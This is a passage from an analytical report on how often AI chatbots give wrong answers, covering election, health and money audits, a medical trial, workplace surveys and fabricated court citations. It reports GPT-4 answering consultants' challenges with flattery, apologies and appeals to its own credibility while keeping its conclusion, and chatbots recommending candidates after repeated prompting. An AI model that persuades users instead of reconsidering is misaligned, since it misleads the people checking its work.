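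The age of the claims probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard tests claims while they are still spreading, before many fact-checkers have dealt with them. Most of the ISD claims were about well-known controversies, and the models did best on past allegations of fraud, which journalists have covered heavily. They did worse on vaguer concerns. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina in at least one language.

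In a case from October 2026, a clip, probably altered with AI, appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the allegation when NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP asked again, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said that little reliable information had existed at the time of the first test, which is a fair explanation of the error, but a false accusation does most of its damage in the first days.

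These audits rarely compare chatbots with the alternative, which for most people is an ordinary search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is an exception. NPR reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to chatbots and search engines. They asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than search engines to leave a false narrative unchallenged, but the AI summaries above search results were more likely to.

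Someone who would otherwise have read the first few search results would have done better with a chatbot on these 30 questions, even with its failure rate of a quarter.

### Elections

Election rules are a hard test for chatbots because they differ between states and change often. In 2024, AP observed an early test in which experts at a workshop judged more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate. The 2026 audits found lower rates of false answers, but they used different questions and standards, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

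In the ISD audit, 71% of the answers in English were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Several models suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

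Models were more reliable when a question mentioned the relevant rule, so voters who already know which rule to ask about get better answers. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 mentioned the signature check.

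In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, 16 percentage points lower than in English (one passage of the report gives 14). GPT-5.5 dropped only from 89% to 82%, while Muse Spark dropped from 61% to 38% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64% to 40%. About 64% of the decline came from incomplete answers, such as those that gave the main rule without the deadline or exception needed to act on it. When asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models fully answered 77% of the questions in English but only 42% in Spanish.

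Outright errors were also more common in Spanish, at 18% of answers compared with 12% in English. Literal translation led some answers to confuse polling places with county election offices. Answers without any citation were especially poor, with only a third complete overall and fewer than one in ten complete in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably had not searched the web in these cases. If so, developers could narrow the gap by making the model search more consistently, though the audit did not test this.

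The IFPG's October audit found that 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Results varied more by chatbot than by question. According to Bot Mutiny, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

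Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface that software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot verify it. The same doubt applies to the ISD audit, which reached five of its six models through an API. Claude trailed ChatGPT in both audits, but this agreement is weaker evidence if both results relied on API access.

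OpenAI objected that an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection has some merit for a separate test that NPR ran itself, in which reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. The objection is much weaker for the 13.9% figure, which came from questions about matters such as deadlines.

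Forum AI's later study of eight models found at least one factual error in almost 40% of election answers, and more errors on voting logistics than on candidates. According to AFP, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Claude wrongly said that Don Davis, a North Carolina congressman, had been a school superintendent, because it confused him with someone else.

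### Health and money

The *BMJ Open* audit judged 124 of 250 chatbot answers to health questions (49.6%) problematic. It tested the chatbots in February 2025, fourteen months before publication, so it included none of the models people were using when the headlines appeared. It also used prompts meant to provoke errors. Such prompts are good for finding where a chatbot fails, but the resulting error rate doesn't show how often patients get bad advice, because most patients do not phrase their questions to push the chatbot towards a mistake.

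In a larger and newer audit of financial advice, the company Saturn put 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, asking each question five times. The 17 current models failed 57% of the time on average. The failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% on those that combined several tax rules with exact figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 39%.

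Saturn ran the study itself, and Randall mentions no outside sponsor. Saturn supplies AI to more than 750 advice firms and gains if the public distrusts free chatbots, so its choice of questions and grading rule deserves scrutiny, but this doesn't mean the errors weren't real. Those Saturn found included invented rules and outdated regulations, stated as confidently as the correct answers.

The consumer organisation Which? found errors of this kind with much simpler questions. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance (an ISA is a British tax-free savings account). The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT accepted the wrong figure and gave advice that could have led the saver to break tax rules. Copilot wrongly claimed that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when an airline cancels or delays a flight. ChatGPT described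 travel insurance as compulsory for the Schengen area, a group of European countries without internal border checks, although UK visitors who need no visa do not have to buy it. A traveller who believed ChatGPT would merely have bought optional insurance.

### Transcripts and clinical notes

Software that transcribes speech can also invent text, which auditors can detect by comparing the transcript with the recording. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of short recordings through 2023 versions of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about a person. Inventions were more likely when recordings had long pauses, which puts people with aphasia, a disorder that disrupts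 speech, at greater risk.

Clinical note-taking tools add another step, in which a language model turns the transcript into a medical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 such notes. They found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47%) and judged that 84 of these could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also found that 3.45% of the transcript sentences contained information that the notes should have included but left out.

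The 1.47% rate is per sentence, but doctors sign whole notes. The 191 inventions in 450 notes average about 0.42 per note, including roughly one serious invention for every five notes. The researchers changed the instructions between experiments as they developed the system, so these figures do not describe a finished product. These inventions are also harder to check than a chatbot's claims about tax or voting, because no public source records what a patient said. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the doctor has only memory to go on.

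### Why the headline rates cannot be compared

In Forum AI's first study, the failure rate depended heavily on the grading rule. When graders counted faults in accuracy, bias or choice of sources, 90% of the chatbots' answers about elections failed, but nearly 36% of the same answers contained at least one factual error.

The effect is harder to notice between audits. Saturn's 57% and IFPG's 13.9% measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots are four times as unreliable on money as on voting. Saturn failed an answer if any required figure, rule, warning or deadline was missing, while IFPG's figure covers only outdated and inaccurate answers. Suppose a full answer to a tax question needs eight elements and a chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass with a probability of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, which happens to match the average pass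 rate Saturn reported.

The published breakdowns allow a rough correction for incomplete answers. Among Saturn's failures, 37.1% were answers that were incomplete in some general way and another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Together these make up 55.5% of the failures, or about 32 points of the 57% failure rate, which leaves 25 points for other failures. The ISD audit can be split in the same way.

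| Grading rule | Voting, English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Voting, Spanish (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Money (Randall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers count as failures | 29% | 45% | 57% |
| Incomplete answers do not count | 12% | 18% | About 25% (calculated) |

IFPG's 13.9% belongs in the bottom row, close to the ISD figure for English. Chatbots still seem to do worse on questions about money than on questions about voting, but only by a factor of about two. Even that comparison is loose, because the questions differ in difficulty and the auditors tested different models. Invented rules, which best fit the definition of fabrication, made up 6.1% of Saturn's failures, or about 3.5% of all answers.

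The lower figures may understate the problem. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of English answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, but they exclude incomplete answers, which their own grading guide defines as ones that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, the figure should be closer to 29%. Only some of the omissions were trivial, so the true share probably lies between the two figures.

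Measures of sourcing vary just as much. The States United Democracy Center, a US group that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI for *AI and Elections* and reports that the tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In the ISD audit, 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary voting questions were government sources. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of citations, and a government source need not be the state's election website.

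### What audits miss

Auditors' questions may differ from the ones people ask. The ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute, so outdated answers were more likely there than in the country as a whole. Other audit questions may be rare in practice. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. That figure is the company's own and covers only those requests. Outside auditors cannot produce a similar figure because they do not have the conversations.

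Most of these audits also grade a single reply, but users often ask follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that this was the most common way of using chatbots for news, at 42%. A second question might bring out the deadline that the first answer omitted, but it might also make the answer worse, because chatbots tend to agree with users who insist. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore treat their good results on false claims as a best case.

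Audits also do not measure whether people check the answers. In the same survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Some auditors give credit for a correct link at the end of a wrong answer, but these figures suggest that such a link protects few readers.

No audit of this kind records what happened to anyone afterwards. A Pennsylvania voter who believed Gemini's date would have requested a mail ballot too late, but might still have voted in person unless they were ill or abroad on election day. The auditor graded one answer to one invented voter, so the audit can't distinguish between these outcomes.

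## Experiments and surveys on people who rely on AI answers

A model's test score doesn't show whether users will ignore its wrong answers or recognise its right ones. In a 2024 medical trial, three language models given descriptions of ten cases named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who discussed the same cases with the same models named one only about a third of the time.

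Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would not show what the chatbots did. People who ask a chatbot about a headache may be younger, more worried or further from a doctor than people who phone a clinic, and any of these differences could affect how well they choose. If researchers decide by lot who gets a chatbot, such differences even out on average, including those that nobody thought to measure. The effect of the chatbot is then simply

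$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{chatbot}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the share of correct decisions in each group. The control group shows how people would have decided without the chatbot, a comparison that audits such as the one in *BMJ Open* lack.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in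 each scenario.

The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants chose one of five levels of care and listed the conditions behind their choice. A list counted as correct if it included at least one condition the doctors had named. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

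The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

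None of the three groups with a model named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users. At those odds, if a third of the model users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's were. The control group was also more likely to identify the most serious conditions.

The models made no detectable difference to participants' choice of care, which matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 responses per group, chance can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the trial rules out the large improvement that the models' scores on medical exams might lead people to expect, but not a small benefit or harm.

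The researchers had published their plan for the human experiment in advance, and similar numbers of people dropped out of each group, which makes some other explanations unlikely. However, the participants were paid volunteers reading about invented illnesses. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written description can convey, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

### Where the conversations went wrong

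Most of the models' advantage disappeared in two places. Participants often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than they did when they had the whole scenario. Participants then often failed to include that condition in their final answer. The two losses multiply:

$$P(\text{user names it}) \approx P(\text{model mentions it}) \times P(\text{user keeps it} \mid \text{model mentions it}).$$

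On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but users named one in no more than 34.5% of cases, so they repeated what the model had mentioned at most half the time. At that rate, even a model that mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation would raise its users' success rate only to about 50%, barely above the control group's estimated 47%.

Users had trouble picking out the correct condition because the models suggested several, an average of 2.21 per conversation. Of the suggested conditions, 34% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

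Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One user who was assessing a case of gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In the most extreme example, two people described the same case of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. The researchers call the two messages very similar, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. A doctor would have asked about this, so the model's error was partly a failure to question the patient. Exam questions don't test for this because they supply the relevant facts.

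The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, a model gave too much weight to a minor detail in the user's message, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". Some users handled the errors well, including one who corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone. Others trusted the models too much, and one explained their choice by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

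Standard tests would not have revealed these problems. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases and did well on different scenarios than people did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how much it helps real ones.

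All three models date from 2024 and are now well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A newer model could help by asking about missing symptoms or by saying which of its suggestions is most likely. Greater medical knowledge would help much less, since the models could already identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases.

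Medical training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### What happens when users push back

Companies often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the model's work before anyone acts on it. But in a Harvard study reported by Axios, when professionals at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) challenged a model's answers, it responded with more persuasion instead of correcting itself.

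Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives a fuller account. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, the model typically added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances that it had worked carefully, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of arguments and appeals to the model's own credibility.

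A model can agree in tone without changing its recommendation, so this does not necessarily conflict with the well-known tendency of chatbots to give in to users who insist. GPT-4 told consultants that their assessment was correct and used "we" as if they had reached the conclusion together. A user could easily take such a reply to mean that the model had reconsidered.

The study is much weaker evidence of harm than the medical trial. Walsh describes no comparison group, so the records show how GPT-4 responded but not whether the consultants made worse decisions as a result. The researchers could have tested this by randomly assigning some consultants to a model that answered challenges neutrally. Many of the prompts also asked for clarification or justification, so giving reasons was an appropriate response to them.

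The education writer Stephen Downes also objects that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If two brands were equally good investments, the choice the model defended was not an error.

Even the size of the study is unclear. Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Perhaps 244 took part and only 72 tried to check the model's answers. The total of 4,339 prompts is consistent with this, since it averages about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 for 72.

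Walsh reports that the researchers advise employees to check facts outside the chat and ask the model for neutral answers, and advise companies to use a second model to criticise the first. Checking facts outside the chat is the safest of these suggestions, because an outside source doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is. But the study, as Walsh describes it, did not test any of them.

### What helps people catch errors

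People can check a draft more easily if they already know what it should contain. Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The drafts often omitted important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted, but the quality of the students' notes generally did not decline. The students could compare each draft with what they had written, whereas participants in the medical trial had nothing similar to compare the models' suggestions with.

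Two-thirds of the Yale students found the AI notes helpful as a first draft, but 21% thought the tool might make it harder for them to learn to write good notes. If those 21% were right, the tool could gradually weaken the skill that made the students' checking effective.

In the medical trial, Command R+, which had access to the web, mentioned a relevant condition to participants more often than the other two models did, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The three models differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Still, it suggests that better-informed answers don't automatically lead to better decisions.

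Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't always stop people from relying on it, so a general warning about hallucinations may not help either. *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings* (Warren, 2025) describes a New York lawyer, fined \$1,000 in 2025, who admitted knowing that AI tools invent citations but had rushed the filing because a client faced deportation.

Employers may have more influence than warnings do on whether workers check AI output. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios doesn't report how many workers the researchers studied or how they measured this, so the finding still needs confirming. It is plausible, though, because checking takes time that workers could spend on tasks their managers do notice.

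### How many companies report harm

Experiments can't show how common such problems are, because researchers choose the task and the participants, but surveys can reach many more workplaces. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). It asked the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI which negative consequences of AI their organisation had experienced at least once in the past year. Of these respondents, 51% reported at least one, and 30% reported a consequence of inaccurate output, which was the most common problem by a wide margin.

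This figure is a share of respondents, whose answers McKinsey weighted by the size of their countries' economies. It does not measure how often AI output was wrong, because a company counts the same whether it had one bad experience or a thousand. One person also answers for the whole company, and in a company with 50,000 employees, that person may never have heard about an error in another department.

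Heavy users also have more chances to experience harm. Companies that profited most from AI reported more negative consequences than others, but they also used it for twice as many purposes, and McKinsey suggests that they use it for more critical work. A high rate of reported harm can therefore reflect greater use rather than worse tools or less careful staff.

Another McKinsey survey, *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), produced a much lower figure, with only about 8% of respondents reporting an AI-related incident. Even so, 74% considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations, and were surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026.

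The two results are compatible because "incident" suggests something more serious than "negative consequence". If an analyst finds a false figure in an AI-written report and spends an afternoon correcting it, the company has experienced a negative consequence of inaccuracy, but few risk managers would record an incident. The 8% also covers AI problems of every kind, so the share of companies with an incident caused by inaccuracy is probably lower.

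Neither survey includes errors that nobody noticed. If respondents knew about only half of the cases in which inaccurate output harmed their organisation, the true figure could be far above 30%. Some may also have blamed AI for a colleague's mistake, which would inflate the figure. McKinsey's August 2026 report does not update its figure for harm from inaccuracy, so 30% remains the company's most recent estimate.

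### Workslop

Poor AI output can also harm people who never used the tool. In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab described "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review*. They use the word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. They surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the US.

*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the survey question. The researchers asked respondents whether they had received work that they believed was AI-generated and that "looks like it completes a task at work, but is actually unhelpful", is of low quality or seems to show too little effort. Respondents then estimated how much of the work they received from colleagues in the past month fitted this description.

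According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of workers had received AI-generated workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. Respondents estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the work they received (The Decoder, *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*). Coworkers sent 40% of it, and staff sent another 18% to their managers. About half of respondents thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, according to Fortune (2025).

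BetterUp puts the cost at \$186 per employee per month, or \$9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The two figures match only if the \$186 applies to the 40% who received workslop:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.40 \times \$186 \times 12 \approx \$8.9 \text{ million}.$$

Across all employees, the cost averages about \$74 per person per month. Even this figure depends on respondents' memory of how long they spent on bad work over a month.

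Collins mainly objects that the survey doesn't account for the work people would have received without AI. Colleagues produced vague slides and padded reports long before ChatGPT, and someone who now sends careless AI work might have sent careless work anyway. The survey also asked only about bad output. If a worker lost two hours to a useless report but saved five with a good AI summary, the survey would record only the loss. The \$9 million therefore estimates time spent on bad work, not productivity lost because of AI.

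Collins also notes that about 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made colleagues seem more capable and trustworthy. Some of them probably answered without reading the question. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a service that promises to help companies get more out of AI.

The survey is also a poor measure of hallucinations. Its definition includes work that is accurate but too long or dull, and respondents had to guess whether AI had written it. The survey mostly captures work with obvious faults, but fabrications do the most damage when they are hard to notice. A busy reader might think a polished report is excellent without noticing that one figure was invented.

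### Benefits and what users would otherwise do

Whether a chatbot does harm overall depends partly on what people would use instead. In the medical trial, people without the chatbot mostly searched the web, often ending on the NHS website, and they were better at naming relevant conditions than those who used the chatbot. Someone without access to reliable health information might still benefit from the same chatbot. In NPR's test, chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than ordinary search engines did.

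*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. The survey asked people who use AI in their jobs which effects on a list matched their experience. Eighty per cent said that AI had improved their productivity, and half said that it helped them make better decisions.

Of the 1,490 people who answered the question, 654 (44%) held top executive positions and 195 were employees without management duties. Among middle managers and ordinary employees, 47% reported at least one negative effect, such as mental fatigue or feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers just below the top level. None of the listed effects concerned wrong answers, so workers whom AI had repeatedly misled could not report this in their answers.

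The medical trial is a reason to be cautious about such self-reports. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing care. They never learned their scores, and most people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't scored either.

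Financial results are harder to misjudge than one's own productivity, but they can have more than one explanation. Only 37% of respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as in 2025. One explanation, which Tinkoff and colleagues emphasise, is that companies have yet to reorganise their work around AI. Some of the time one employee saves may also be lost when another has to check and correct the work, as the workslop survey suggests. To tell these explanations apart, a company could give AI tools to randomly chosen teams and measure the whole organisation's finished work, along with the hours that colleagues spend fixing mistakes.

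## Fabricated citations in court filings and scientific papers

Citations provide better evidence of AI errors than surveys, whose respondents can report only the errors they noticed and still remember. A citation names a particular case or paper, so anyone with access to the right index can check whether it exists. Courts and journals also keep their documents, and usually publish them, with a date and the signer's name, so researchers can check the citations years later.

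Researchers document false citations in court filings by collecting decisions in which a judge has already found one. To find them in scientific papers, researchers scan millions of papers and check every reference they can.

### A register of court cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in law. His list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

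Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin makes a few exceptions at his discretion. He does not try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court. If a judge ignores an invented case and decides the dispute on other grounds, the database normally omits that dispute.

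Each of Charlotin's entries gives the court, the date, who used AI, the tool, the kind of error and the outcome. In most entries for January 2026, the tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In those cases, the evidence that AI was involved is often the fake citation itself rather than an admission or a chat log.

The table shows how the list has grown. The early figures come from Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, and from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The October figure comes from Vaquill (2026), a company blog's analysis of the database.

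| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | — |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

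Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarters are based on decision dates, he found about 230 of the older decisions, roughly a quarter, after the year ended. The drop from the second quarter to the third is 59 cases, so late additions on a similar scale could cancel it.

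Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* used the same database to argue that the problem was accelerating in the United States, which had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because half a year can bring more cases than the whole previous year even if the second quarter brings fewer than the first.

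### Who appears in the register

Of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026, 1,492 (68%) came from the United States. Robert notes that Charlotin's coverage of the country is particularly strong because its court records are easier to get. The high share therefore does not show that American lawyers and litigants are unusually careless.

People representing themselves accounted for about 60% of the American cases listed at the start of June 2026 and lawyers for about 40%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classifies 64% of them as self-represented, 18% as involving lawyers and law firms, and 18% as mixed or unclear. Unlike Charlotin's list, Lee's also includes suspected and disputed cases.

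These shares don't establish that people without a lawyer are more likely to file invented cases, though that may well be true. Lee gives the same warning about his own shares. The likelihood also depends on how many filings each group makes. In the American split, self-represented people account for 60% of the cases and lawyers for 40%. If self-represented people wrote half of all court filings, their cases per filing would be 1.5 times the lawyers'. If they wrote a tenth of the filings, the ratio would be 13.5.

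Both groups mostly used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Specialised legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which such tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases.

### Why the count is not a rate

The number of cases in the database depends on much more than how often AI invents citations. Roughly,

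$$C = N \times u \times f \times d \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings, $u$ is the share written with AI, $f$ is the share of those that contain a fabrication, $d$ is the share of fabrications that somebody catches and a judge then writes about, and $r$ is the share of those decisions that reach the database. Only $f$ describes the reliability of the tools and the care of the people who use them. If the share of filings written with AI doubled while $f$ halved, the count would stay the same.

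Charlotin attributes the recent decline to a fall in $f$. That is plausible, but judges who have seen many fake citations might also strike out briefs without writing about the reason, which would lower $d$. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that legal hallucination rates do not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. If that also holds for the newest models, better models can't fully explain the decline.

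Even the number of published decisions on fabricated citations is uncertain. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library found that, at about the same time, the legal database Lexis had put warnings about unverified citations on 889 decisions, and Westlaw had put them on 797. England and Wales have no official count. Journalists at The Guardian searched for cases themselves and found at least 25 from 2026, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*.

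Judges do not always check for hallucinations, either. In a January 2026 case against the city of Topeka, Kansas, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI but did not establish whether his brief contained any. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he developed, which identified at least two hallucinations.

Charlotin, who compiled the count, does not consider hallucinations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. The figure of 2,334 is small compared with the number of documents that courts receive, but it includes only people who were caught, so it can't support either his reassurance or the more alarming headlines.

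### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first case involving fabricated citations to attract worldwide attention. Charlotin lists an earlier one from Western Australia, where a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities in an appeal that the court dismissed in May 2023.

Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT to find cases that supported him. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and supplied what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm \$5,000 in total, mainly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record.

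Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion in *Mata* as an example. Westlaw and Lexis load new opinions along with their attachments, so both added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases it cited. Within days, they replaced the text with an image. UNC Law Library reports that, by Lexis's count, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times as of June 2026. Only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and explained the danger of invented cases.

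### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In a New York trademark dispute, a lawyer cited sixty cases, fourteen of which did not exist, and wasted many chances to correct the error. The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of online sellers, including Affable Avenue. The account below follows Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026).

Affable's lawyer filed his brief on 20 June 2025. Two days later, a lawyer for another defendant emailed him a list of faulty citations and asked him to withdraw the brief by the following afternoon. At least thirteen of the cases did not exist, and eight more were real but did not contain the words the brief quoted from them.

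Affable's lawyer blamed the loss of a research subscription and asked his colleague to check a corrected draft. He then falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. On 26 June the colleague told the judge about it.

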